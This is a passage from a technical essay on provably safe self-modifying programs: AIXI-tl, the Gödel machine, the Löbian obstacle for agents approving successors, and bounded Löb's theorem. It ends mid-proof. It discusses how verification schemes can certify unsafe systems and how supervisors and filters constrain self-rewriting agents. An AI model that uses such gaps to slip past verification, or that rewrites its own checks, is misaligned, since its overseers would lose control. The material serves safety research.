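"Shortest" in the title refers to another theorem, in which the algorithm starts from the shortest program that provably computes the same function as p\*. The algorithm and this program together are only a fixed amount longer than the program alone, and their running time has the same bound as before. Longer programs can therefore reduce the running time by at most a constant factor and a constant number of steps.

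The restriction to provable programs is essential. Manuel Blum showed in the 1960s that some functions have no fastest program, because for every program that computes them, there is another that is much faster. Hutter avoids this difficulty by ignoring faster programs without a proof.

Hutter's algorithm returns wrong answers if its proof system is inconsistent, because the system then proves that wrong programs are correct. A proof that the algorithm is correct would therefore also prove that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. So a self-modifying program that used this system as its verifier could not certify Hutter's algorithm as an equivalent replacement for p\*, although people who trust the system can see that it is one.

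### AIXI-tl: proofs that a program does not overrate itself

The algorithm above computes a fixed function, but an agent in an unknown environment has to choose actions that bring high reward later. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, defines an ideal agent, later called AIXI, that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so Hutter adds a version with limits, AIXI-tl.

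AIXI-tl runs many candidate programs, each of which outputs an action and a rating, its estimate of the reward it would earn from then on. AIXI-tl follows the candidate with the highest rating. Because a bad candidate could output a very high rating, AIXI-tl uses only candidates with a proof that their rating never exceeds their true expected reward, whatever has happened before. Hutter calls such a program a valid approximation.

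The design limits the length of a proof to L, the length of a candidate to l, and each candidate's computing time per cycle to t. A cycle consists of one action and the environment's response.

1. Before the first action, go through all strings of L bits. Keep each program for which one of them is a proof of validity.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps. If one does not finish, set its rating to 0.
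4. Carry out the action of the program with the highest rating, observe the result and return to step 3.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a longer account of the design, gives a set-up time of O(L² · 2ᴸ) and a time per cycle of O(2ˡ · t). If l is 20 and t is a million, each cycle takes about 10¹² steps, as in the Levin search example. The set-up takes much longer because a proof about a program has to contain a description of that program. With L at only 100 bits, the formula gives about 10³⁴ steps before the agent first acts.

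The optimality theorem guarantees that AIXI-tl always has at least as high a rating as any program within the three limits, but a program with a higher rating can still earn a lower reward. Suppose one program would earn 90 but can justify a rating of only 10, while another would earn 40 and can justify a rating of 30. AIXI-tl follows the second program and earns 50 less than it would have with the first. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* acknowledges this and two related gaps: some valid programs have no proof of validity, and others have only proofs longer than L.

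A program can make its own validity easy to prove by checking its rating in each cycle and printing 0 when it cannot justify a higher one. Verifiers use a similar safe default after a timeout. By defaulting to 0, the program avoids false claims but gives up good actions whose value is hard to prove.

Switching between candidates is another difficulty. In a chess game, one program may prepare an attack that another cannot continue. Switching programs matters less between games than in the middle of one.

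### The Gödel machine's target theorem

AIXI-tl finishes its whole proof search before it earns any reward. In Schmidhuber's example of why this is wasteful, the environment gives a reward each time the agent presses a lever. A short proof can show that the agent should interrupt the search and start pressing, but AIXI-tl cannot act on it because its search procedure is fixed.

In the Gödel machine, the search procedure is part of the code that the machine can rewrite. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment, the rewards and the utility function u, which is usually the expected total reward for the rest of the machine's life. The proof searcher produces a candidate rewrite, called switchprog, and tries to prove a target theorem of this form:

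u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here s(t₁) is the machine's state at time t₁, and Env(t₁) is the environment's state at that time. The sign ⊕ means that one bit of the machine's state, the switchbit, is set to the value shown and the rest is unchanged. If the switchbit is 1, the machine runs switchprog, which may replace any of the software. If it is 0, the machine keeps running its present code, including the search. The theorem is therefore that switching at time t₁ has higher utility than not switching.

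The time t₁ must be in the future, because checking the proof and making the switch take time. A proof about step 5,000,000 is useless if the searcher completes it at step 5,000,001. When a target theorem appears, a built-in routine checks whether enough time remains before t₁. If so, it sets the switchbit, waits until t₁ has passed, and then starts switchprog.

Six instructions can alter the stored proof. For example, they can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or add a theorem about the machine's current state, which the machine has just read from its own memory. None can add an unjustified line, so the machine does not need to check the finished proof separately. Because reading the state can change it, the instruction that reads it does not read any part of memory that would change during the reading.

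### The search schedule

The Gödel machine does not write out proofs symbol by symbol. It runs programs that produce proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each technique w has a probability P(w). If the language has K instructions, for example, a technique of m instructions can have probability K⁻ᵐ. The initial searcher is a version of Levin search that works in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i it does the following for every technique with P(w) of at least 2⁻ⁱ:

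1. Run w until it halts, makes an error or has used 2ⁱ × P(w) steps.
2. Undo its changes to the working memory.

For example, suppose a technique has probability 1/1,024 and needs 1,000 steps to prove a target theorem. It first runs in phase 10, for one step. Its allowance doubles with each phase and reaches 1,024 steps in phase 20, so the technique succeeds in that phase. The probabilities of all techniques add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and all 20 phases together take fewer than 2.1 million, not counting time spent undoing changes.

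Ordinary Levin search assumes that a program gives the same result each time it runs. A proof technique can read the machine's changing state, so running it again may produce a different proof.

Schmidhuber also describes how the searcher can reuse its successes if the first rewrite leaves it in place. It can spend half its time on techniques that begin with the most recent successful one and half on new ones. The method comes from his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, which searches for programs instead of proofs. In one experiment, OOPS first learned to print a row of 1s followed by equally many 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days it used parts of that solution to find a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. The program solved the puzzle for up to 30 disks, which takes over a billion moves. The experiment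 shows that such a search can work if suitable instructions keep the solutions short. But the puzzle's solutions are easy to check, and OOPS did not have to prove anything about its own future.

### Global optimality and the value of waiting

According to Theorem 4.1 of the Gödel machine paper, any rewrite made through a target theorem is globally optimal if the utility function can be formalised and the axioms are consistent. "Globally optimal" here means that starting the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later.

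The proof is short. Keeping the present code means continuing the search, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the benefit of all later rewrites. If the left-hand side is greater, switching now is better than waiting for any later rewrite.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 seconds left and earns 1 unit of reward per second. Rewrite A would double this to 2 units but remove the searcher. If the machine keeps its code, the searcher will find rewrite B, which earns 10 units per second.

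| Course of action | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Switch to A now | 2,000 |
| Wait, and find B after 100 seconds | 100 + 9,000 = 9,100 |
| Wait, and find B after 950 seconds | 950 + 500 = 1,450 |

The target theorem for A is false if B is 100 seconds away, so a sound system cannot prove it. If B is 950 seconds away, the theorem is true and the machine should switch. A verifier that checks only whether A earns more than the old code would accept A in both cases.

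The Gödel machine's designers do not fix in advance when its proof search will stop. The searcher runs until a rewrite changes or removes it. The machine can stop the search or give it less time only after proving that doing so is worthwhile. For example, it may delete the searcher in an environment that rewards endless repetition of one simple action.

But A is harder to justify, because the machine has to prove a theorem about everything the searcher might find later. It does not always need exact values, because it only has to show which side is greater. Suppose a version of A keeps the searcher unchanged. If the searcher then finds B after 100 seconds, this version earns 200 + 9,000 = 9,200 units, 100 more than waiting. A general proof might show that the new code does at least as well at every moment, whatever the searcher finds. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes part of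 the searcher twice as fast with negligible overhead. He expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones.

He illustrates time pressure with a robot that must avoid hunger. Its fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It cannot plan the best route in time, but it can make a limited change now, such as setting off, and leave the details for later. For this example he uses a target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which permits any rewrite that provably does no harm.

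If the searcher fails to prove a true target theorem, the machine goes on waiting even though waiting is the worse choice. Theorem 4.1 covers only the rewrites that the machine makes, and does not guarantee that it will make a rewrite at the right time or at all.

### How much the optimality claims promise

A rewrite can be "globally optimal" in the theorem's sense even if a better program exists. If the current searcher would need longer than the machine's remaining lifetime to find B, then B adds nothing to the value of waiting, and the machine can optimally adopt A. Two machines with the same axioms and goals but different initial searchers can therefore make different rewrites that are both "globally optimal".

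The result also depends on the utility function and the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the theorem needs them to be sound. As an earlier section showed, consistent axioms can prove that a program will output 1 when it actually runs forever. If the reward depends on that output, the machine can prove a false target theorem and make a harmful rewrite.

Large constants are a more immediate obstacle. Schmidhuber says the constant slowdown of Levin search and of Hutter's designs is typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He argues that the Gödel machine can escape this slowdown by rewriting its own searcher. But the original searcher has to find the first rewrite, and it has a large constant too. With a set of 50 instructions, a proof technique 100 instructions long has probability 50⁻¹⁰⁰, so the searcher needs about 10¹⁷⁰ steps in total to run that technique for one step.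 The machine can speed up its search only if some useful rewrite has a very short proof technique. Schmidhuber suggests adding useful theorems as axioms at the start but does not specify which ones.

Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, objects that assuming such a searcher almost feels like cheating. He argues that if a Gödel machine could achieve general intelligence, building one must be just as hard. Schmidhuber's remark that the searcher only has to compare two utilities partly answers this objection, since comparing them can be easier than calculating them. It does not explain how the machine would find the proof in a reasonable time.

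Schmidhuber answers several other objections:

- **The real world is uncertain.** The axioms can include probability theory, and the machine then proves statements about expected reward. This works if the axioms describe the possible environments correctly.
- **Later rewrites could be destructive.** The target theorem covers the whole future after the switch, including all later rewrites, so a proof for the first change takes them into account.
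- **The machine could replace its goal with one that is easier to satisfy.** It would first have to prove that the replacement is useful according to its present goal.
- **Undecidability makes some improvements unprovable.** The machine ignores them.
- **Automated theorem proving is too hard.** Computers already contributed to important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, and humans face the same limits.

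The last answer was weak in 2006, because people had planned the four colour proof and used computers to work through its many cases. It is stronger now that agents based on language models write long formal proofs, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues. But people still chose those theorems, and none of the theorems was about how the future utility of two versions of a running machine compares.

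### Building a Gödel machine

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked with him on an implementation. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview with Steunebrink about its progress. The design had a Solver that did the useful work, a Searcher that looked for provably beneficial changes, and a Scheduler that divided the time between them. The Searcher could read and change all three.

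Steunebrink had built a platform called Sleight, which translates programs written in the language Scheme and runs them on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A program on Sleight can inspect and change its own source code, its variables and the record of its unfinished function calls. Sleight divides computation into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an average desktop computer, a program had about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. A program could disable itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

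The theory mostly assumes that a program can examine and alter running code. The platform solved the practical problem of how to do it. By default, Sleight pauses the process under inspection so that its state doesn't change. It can also let the process continue, but then inspecting it changes the state being read.

The proof search remained unfinished. In October 2013 Steunebrink described the full Gödel machine as ongoing work. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that the machine could reason about them, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself and has limited time and memory. He was not very optimistic that anyone could start such a machine and wait for it to improve, and he expected to need a lot of interaction, testing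 and correction. Later systems named after the Gödel machine accept changes based on tests instead of proofs.

### Faster search under an unchanged acceptance rule

All these schedules change the order in which a search reaches its candidates, but not which candidates the checker accepts. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measures this difference in a program-repair experiment small enough to cover every case. The experiment uses explicit search procedures and no neural network.

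Each program takes 4 or 8 bits as input and combines them in a binary tree. Every junction of the tree is an AND, an OR or an XOR (which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1). The initial program uses AND everywhere. The repair agent has to change the junctions until the program computes a hidden target function. A verifier tests each candidate on every possible input and either accepts it or returns the first input on which it is wrong, with the correct output.

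Lu compares two ways of searching the same candidates in the same order. Blind search submits every candidate to the verifier. Guided search stores the verifier's counterexamples and skips any candidate that disagrees with one of them. For example, with 4 input bits, the AND program outputs 0 on the input 0001, where the target outputs 1. Of the 27 possible programs, 15 also output 0 there, so this counterexample rules them all out.

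The experiment covered every reachable target in 16 orders, for 36,864 paired runs in total. An edit rule determined which junctions the agent could change.

| Input bits | Junctions open to change | Reachable targets | Mean verifier calls, blind | Mean verifier calls, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lowest level only | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | All | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | Lowest level only | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
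| 8 | All | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

With 8 bits and all junctions open, guided search never needed more than 35 verifier calls. With a cutoff of 35 calls, it would find all 2,187 targets, while blind search would find only 35 (1.6%), whatever order it used. Without a cutoff, both searches find every target and return the same program for each. Guided search never skips a correct program, because a correct program agrees with every true counterexample.

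Guided search reduces computing time by much less than the ratio of about 100 to 1, because it still examines each candidate that it skips, and Lu's count leaves out this work. The advantage is greatest when a verifier call takes far longer than a comparison with stored examples, as it would if each call started a long proof search.

Changing the edit rule, by contrast, can determine whether the search can reach a correct program. One target outputs 1 if the first half of the bits are all 1 or the second half are all 1. If the agent can change only the lowest level, the top junction remains an AND. When the first half is all 1s and the second half is all 0s, the target outputs 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn a row of 0s into 0, so the second half passes a 0 to the top junction and the program outputs 0. No search can find a correct program under this rule, however long it runs. Letting the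 agent change every junction makes the target reachable, but it also raises the number of candidates from 81 to 2,187 and the mean number of guided calls from 5.56 to 10.42.

New axioms likewise give a proof search more candidates to try, so it may find fewer of the old theorems before the cutoff.

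## Whether a bounded prover can trust itself and its successor

Most changes to a self-modifying program leave most of its code unchanged, so a program that acts only on proofs will usually consider successors that also act only on proofs. It can't list a successor's future actions, because they depend on proofs the successor hasn't found yet, so it has to judge how the successor decides. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained why this is difficult in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that decide as it does, and those successors can do the same.

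### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a simple agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof in a system T that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback action if it is missing or invalid. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

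Now suppose the suggested action is to install a successor of the same design, which uses a system T′. The agent could justify this as follows:

1. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the old one. The agent establishes this from its description of the environment.
2. In every situation, the successor either takes its fallback action or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good. The successor's code shows this.
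3. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.

Step 3 is reflection for T′. In the terms of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), T trusts T′ about a statement φ if T proves "if T′ proves φ, then φ is true".

If T and T′ are the same system, Löb's theorem blocks step 3. T can prove the step for a particular action only if it already proves that this action is at least as good as the fallback. But the step must cover every action the successor might take, so T would have to prove that the fallback is the worst policy available. If T also proves that some action, such as deleting the safety checks, is worse than the fallback, T is inconsistent. With a consistent system such as standard set theory, the agent cannot complete the argument and rejects even a successor with a harmless change.

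Adding step 3 as an axiom makes matters worse. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that has to press a button but may do so at any time. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same position at the next step. With the axiom, it can prove that waiting is fine, because at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. It therefore waits, and since every step is the same, it never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses standard set theory can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. A proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues did bring it back, even though it used probabilities instead of proofs.

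### A chain of weaker systems

The simplest way to complete step 3 is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus reflection for Tₙ. An agent using T₇ can accept a successor using T₆, which can accept one using T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows only a thousand rewrites. All these systems are consistent if set theory is consistent with the added axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set, exists. The successors can also prove less than their predecessors. Since stronger axioms can make proofs much shorter, an agent late in the chain may time out on a claim that an earlier agent proved within the same cutoff.

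Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle when they consider a successor with the same axioms. They also object to the target theorem, which requires a rewrite to be strictly better than keeping the old code. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later prove anything and, by luck, adopt the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than waiting.

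### What a cutoff changes

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length. For each fixed k and φ, T does prove □ₖ φ → φ, which means "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ is true". There are two cases:

- **φ has such a proof.** T then proves φ, and □ₖ φ → φ follows at once.
- **φ has no such proof.** T can check every string of at most k symbols and prove that none is a proof of φ. The condition □ₖ φ is then false, so the implication holds.

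When φ has no proof of at most k symbols, a system can prove □ₖ φ → φ by checking every possible proof up to that length. This method fails without a cutoff because no finite check covers all proofs. With a cutoff it works, but the check takes a number of symbols exponential in k, so the resulting proof may be too long to find. Shorter proofs may exist, but their length must still grow with k. If φ is "0 = 1", then □ₖ φ → φ immediately gives the bounded consistency statement Con(k). A proof of general trust in a prover with cutoff k is therefore at least about as long as a proof of Con(k), so it needs at least kᵋ symbols for some positive ε.

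Limiting trust to statements about safety does not avoid this problem if T has a short proof that some action is unsafe. Trust then implies that no proof of at most k symbols shows this action to be safe. But any proof of a contradiction in T could be extended by a few symbols to prove the action safe, so T has again proved Con(n) for an n slightly below k.

The cutoff also weakens the objection to Gödel machines. A machine with a finite lifetime can reach only proofs up to some length n. It could rule out finding an inconsistency by chance by proving Con(n), the statement that no proof of length up to n derives a contradiction, if it has time for a proof of that length.

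### A successor with a cutoff of its own

Suppose the old program searches for proofs in a sound system T up to a cutoff of k symbols, and its successor searches in the same system up to a cutoff of k′ symbols. The successor takes an action only if it finds a proof that the action is safe. The old program needs a proof of at most k symbols that the successor is safe whatever actions are proposed to it. The limits on k′ below are an inference from the results on proof length, not a published theorem about self-modification.

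An upper limit comes from a variant of Pérez-Acle's self-checking program. Let b be the action "search for a proof of at most k′ symbols that b is safe, and perform the forbidden operation if the search succeeds". A sound system has no such proof, so the search fails and b is safe. Now suppose the old program has proved the successor safe in j symbols:

1. The proof implies that if the search in b succeeds, then b is safe, because the successor would carry out b in that case.
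2. By its construction, b is unsafe if the search succeeds.
3. The search therefore fails, and b is safe.

This proves that b is safe in j + s symbols, where s is the length of the extra reasoning. That reasoning is mostly a description of the search, and its length grows only slowly with k′. Since b has no safety proof of k′ symbols or fewer, j + s must exceed k′. If k′ is k + s or more, then j must exceed k, so the old program cannot accept the successor because it can use at most k symbols.

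In the other direction, Pudlák's method for proving Con(n) shows that every line of a short proof is true. It should therefore prove, in a number of symbols polynomial in k′, that every action with a short safety proof is safe. The table assumes that k is 1,000,000, s is 5,000 and the polynomial is k′², but the real values depend on the proof system.

| Successor's cutoff k′ | Does the old program have a short enough proof? |
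|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Yes |
| Between 1,000 and 1,005,000 | The bounds do not settle this |
| 1,005,000 or more | No |

An exact copy has k′ = k and falls in the unsettled range. Its safety proof would have to be longer than k − s symbols but no longer than k. Such a proof would also prove Con(n) for an n just below k, in about n symbols. Whether that is possible is the bounded consistency problem, which Duclaux and colleagues call open.

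If the proof needs k′² symbols, the cutoffs shrink quickly from one successor to the next, from 1,000,000 to 1,000, then to 31 and 5. This resembles the chain from T₇ to T₀, except that the axioms stay the same. The cutoff does not have to shrink when the old program has stronger axioms than its successor. If the old program uses T₇ and the successor uses T₆, reflection covers proofs of every length, and a short proof is enough for any k′.

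The upper limit on k′ applies only if the successor might have to judge an action like b. If its possible actions don't include programs like b, only the weaker bound from Con(k′) remains, and even that requires a provably unsafe action. The "yes" in the table depends on Pudlák's method carrying over to safety statements. If it doesn't, only the exponentially long check remains. If the cutoffs limit computing time, the old program may not find a proof in time even if one exists.

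### Successors that raise their cutoff

A successor may start with a small cutoff and double it after each timeout. T can prove □ₖ φ → φ for each number k, with a separate proof for each. But the old program needs a single proof that covers all the cutoffs the successor will use. The statement "for every k, □ₖ φ → φ" is equivalent to reflection for φ, since every proof has a finite length. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if T proves φ.

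A successor that runs forever can face the same problem even if it does not plan to raise its cutoff. With a fixed cutoff, it can prove only finitely many statements, so one bounded proof of trust covers all its decisions. But if it has to prove something about its present situation, and describes that situation by everything it has observed, the description eventually exceeds any fixed cutoff. The successor must then either always take its default action or raise the cutoff. It can avoid this choice by proving general rules that apply to many situations, or by summarising its observations in a fixed amount of memory.

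### Theories that justify endless rewrites

Fallenstein and Soares report a result by Fallenstein that allows endless rewrites for statements of the form "for every number n, a property that a program can check holds for n", such as "the system breaks no rule in its first n steps". There is an infinite sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which proves reflection for the next one on these statements. An earlier section showed that consistency is enough to rule out false theorems of this form.

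The index now rises with each rewrite, so it never runs out. The theories still weaken in one respect, since each proves the consistency of the next, which the next cannot prove itself.

Comparisons of expected reward can also take this form if later rewards count for less and the total weight is finite. The statement "plan A earns at least as much as plan B" then becomes a list of finite checks, one for each pair of numbers m and n. Each check tests whether A's reward in the first m steps, plus the maximum possible reward afterwards, is at least B's reward in the first n steps. The statement "the agent eventually presses the button" does not have this form.

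Fallenstein's **parametric polymorphism** lets the old program and its successor use the same system. The system contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. For every statement, it has an axiom that if κ > 0 and the system proves the statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. The program accepts a change if it can prove that no violation occurs in the next κ steps.

Suppose a successor with the same rule takes over after one safe step. If it finds a proof that its action is safe for κ steps, the axiom implies that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the first step gives κ safe steps, so the old program can accept the successor. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The old program's proof stays short however large the successor's cutoff is, because the axiom covers proofs of every length.

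The axiom avoids Löb's theorem because the system cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. For κ = 0 the axiom makes no claim, so everything the system proves is true. For κ = 1 the axiom states only that the theorems hold for 0, which they do, and the same argument covers every larger number. People outside the system can therefore conclude that an accepted change is safe for any finite number of steps. The system itself cannot prove this, and the method does not suit goals that the program may reach at any time.

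In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented reflection in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They built a model of the logic inside the logic itself, so that any statement with a proof is true in the model and therefore true. The construction needs a large-cardinal axiom, which assumes that a very large infinite set exists. To cover programs that replace themselves, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets. A computer can check the reasoning, but users have to accept axioms much stronger than those needed to verify ordinary software.

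Another possibility is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they can express self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements. These may suit modeling an agent's beliefs, but they do not remove the obstacle for a program that searches for proofs in arithmetic or set theory, because provability in those systems satisfies the conditions for Löb's theorem.

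*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers algorithms that estimate a quantity from arguments weaker than proofs. Such an algorithm might raise its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, before it has the argument itself. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, but this is a conjecture, and a verifier that relied on such estimates would no longer have a proof. Demski's *Understanding Trust* also moves away from formal proof and considers agents that maximise expected utility. He cautions that a desirable property rarely carries over to successors on its own, because it usually depends on other properties of the agent that must carry over too.

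### Approving the rule by which a successor decides

A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes an easier test. The old program would only have to prove that its successor acts solely on safety proofs in T and creates only successors with the same restriction. It would not have to prove that the successor's actions are safe. The commenter acknowledges that the programs could then never improve their basic logic.

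*Working through a small tiling result* develops a similar idea for a program that has to decide whether to accept some chocolate and whether to accept another program as its successor. Every program in the chain should accept the chocolate. If the program demands a proof that all later successors will do so, it cannot accept a copy of itself. The essay therefore defines a program as good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in the same sense.

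The program accepts a successor when it finds a proof that the successor is good. To accept a copy of itself, it must prove that the copy accepts the chocolate and that whatever the copy accepts is provably good. The second part is trivial, since the copy accepts only programs it has proved good. The proof is just as easy for a copy with a larger cutoff, because a proof found under any cutoff is still a proof.

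The drawback is that T can't prove that the later programs will accept the chocolate, although people who believe T is sound can conclude this by considering the programs one at a time. The essay also describes a sensible successor that fails the test, a program that accepts other programs based on a proof that a proof of their goodness exists.

The test also becomes unsafe if the goal has no deadline. Suppose a program counts as good if it either presses a button now or hands over to a provably good successor. For a program that always hands over to a copy of itself, the sentence "this program is good" is then equivalent to its own provability. Henkin asked about such sentences, and Löb's theorem shows that they are provable, so the program passes the test without ever pressing the button.

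### Proving behaviour without trusting proofs

Many useful guarantees do not depend on whether a successor's proofs are correct. Suppose a controller must never set a motor above 50 revolutions per second, and every command passes through a few lines of code that reduce higher values to 50. The old program can prove that the limit holds by checking those lines and checking that no command can bypass them. It can then accept any planner that leaves those lines and the access to the motor unchanged, even one that uses inconsistent axioms. The proof of the limit doesn't get longer if the cutoff for the planner's proof search rises.

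*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses a related restriction, in which the new agent may think but not act. In a self-modifying program, this could mean limiting which parts of the code it may rewrite. For example, a new search routine could look for proofs while the old verifier still checks them and decides what to do. The old program then has to check individual results instead of accepting in advance every judgement the new routine might make.

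These methods work best when a program can detect a forbidden action at the moment it occurs. A filter can enforce a speed limit, but it can't determine whether a long plan will end well. The protected part also cannot improve, so a mistake in the filter or the old verifier stays in every later version.

A requirement that a successor do at least as well as the old program would is also easier to meet. An exact copy meets it because it behaves identically, so no proof that T is sound is needed. A successor with a faster version of one component may also qualify if that version provably gives the same answers. But successors can then inherit any fault in the old program's behaviour.

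In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard questions whether agents need theories of infinite sets. He cites physics that limits the universe to 10¹²⁰ bits of information and proposes a consistent and complete theory for agents in such a universe. The theory avoids the incompleteness theorems, but it doesn't make the proofs short. Pérez-Acle's results on finite machines show that an exact check can take about as long as running the program and need more memory than the program does. An agent inside a finite universe could not carry out every such check.

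### Whether a guarantee survives self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem on whether safety survives self-modification is correct under its assumptions, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. Let Φ be an operation that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). According to the theorem, no procedure can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The theorem assumes that the function computed by Φ(x) depends only on the function computed by x, that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never produces output is unsafe and has an unsafe successor.

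He concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe after the next change. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ removes the outputs for all inputs except 0. The successor is therefore never safe, so a procedure that always answers "no" is right about every safe program. The undecidable question is whether the original program was safe.

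The theorem also does not cover the counterexample from the first section, a program that keeps a sound verifier and makes only the changes it accepts. The theorem assumes at least one change from safe to unsafe, which such a program never makes. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem may also not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes. Löb's theorem still limits what a program can prove about its own chain of successors, but it doesn't make the chain unsafe.

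His argument about supervisors has a similar gap. He argues that an AI system supervising another must be equally general and also modify itself, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a fixed proof checker can check a safety proof for a program far more complex than itself. The sequence of supervisors can stop there, although people still have to trust the checker and its axioms.

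Another of his theorems states that every bounded verification scheme can certify an unsafe system at every stage of its development. The proof assumes that the verifier checks the system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs at each stage, so the system can behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. The theorem is a valid warning about test suites, including ones that grow over time, but it doesn't apply to proof checkers.

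Gumbau Mezquita also warns that if new code starts running while a proof-based verifier is still checking it, nobody knows during that time whether the code is safe. The old program can prevent this by staying in control until the verifier finishes, and a cutoff limits how long that takes.

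## Bounded Löb's theorem and self-fulfilling proofs

In the previous section, Löb's theorem prevented a program from proving that its own proofs are reliable. The theorem also implies that if finding a proof of a statement would make the statement true, then under certain conditions the statement has a proof, and a program with a large enough cutoff finds it. Such proofs can help programs cooperate, but they can also lead a program to make a bad choice, even though they are valid.

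The standard example is DupocBot, which cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet and k is large, both cooperate. This is surprising because each copy seems to need a proof about the other's search, which is itself a search for a proof about the first one's search, and so on. No proof of k symbols could contain this infinite regress, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Andrew Critch, who published a bounded version of Löb's theorem in 2019, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument.

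### What the bounded theorem assumes

Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that mentions the cutoff k, such as "two copies of DupocBot with cutoff k cooperate". Let S be the proof system, and let log k be the number of binary digits in k. The theorem makes five assumptions about S:

1. S can express every computable function.
2. S can write the number k in at most a constant multiple of log k symbols.
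3. A proof of "A implies B" with a symbols and a proof of A with b symbols combine into a proof of B with a + b symbols plus a small overhead.
4. A proof that φ(k) holds for every k yields a proof for any particular k, with a length of order log k.
5. If φ has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, S can prove this fact, □_ℓ φ, in at most E(ℓ) symbols. The function E is the cost of checking a proof inside the system.

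S must also be able to prove assumptions 3 to 5 about itself. Two further assumptions concern the cutoff f(k), a computable function that may simply be k:

6. For every constant c, f(k) exceeds E(c · log k) once k is large enough.
7. S has a single proof that □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k above some number k₁.

The conclusion is that, for some threshold k̂, S proves p(k) for all k > k̂. By assumption 4, each of these statements has a proof of length order log k, which is far below k for large k.

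Assumption 7 requires one proof that covers every k. As the previous section explained, this is much stronger than requiring a separate proof for each k.

### The proof, and where the cutoff matters

The proof needs two intermediate limits, g(k) and h(k). The limit g(k) has to grow faster than log k, h(k) faster than E(g(k)), and f(k) faster than h(k).

1. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". S proves this equivalence for all k at once, so using it for a particular k takes a number of symbols of order log k.
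2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Together with the equivalence, it gives a proof of □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k) that is only slightly longer.
3. S can check the supposed proof of ψ(k) and so prove □_{g(k)} ψ(k). This takes up to E(g(k)) symbols, so h(k) must be at least that large.
4. Steps 2 and 3 combine into a proof of p(k) with at most g(k) + h(k) symbols and an overhead of order log k. The cutoff f(k) must be at least as large as this sum.
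5. By assumption 7, p(k) is then true. S has therefore proved □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k) for all large k.
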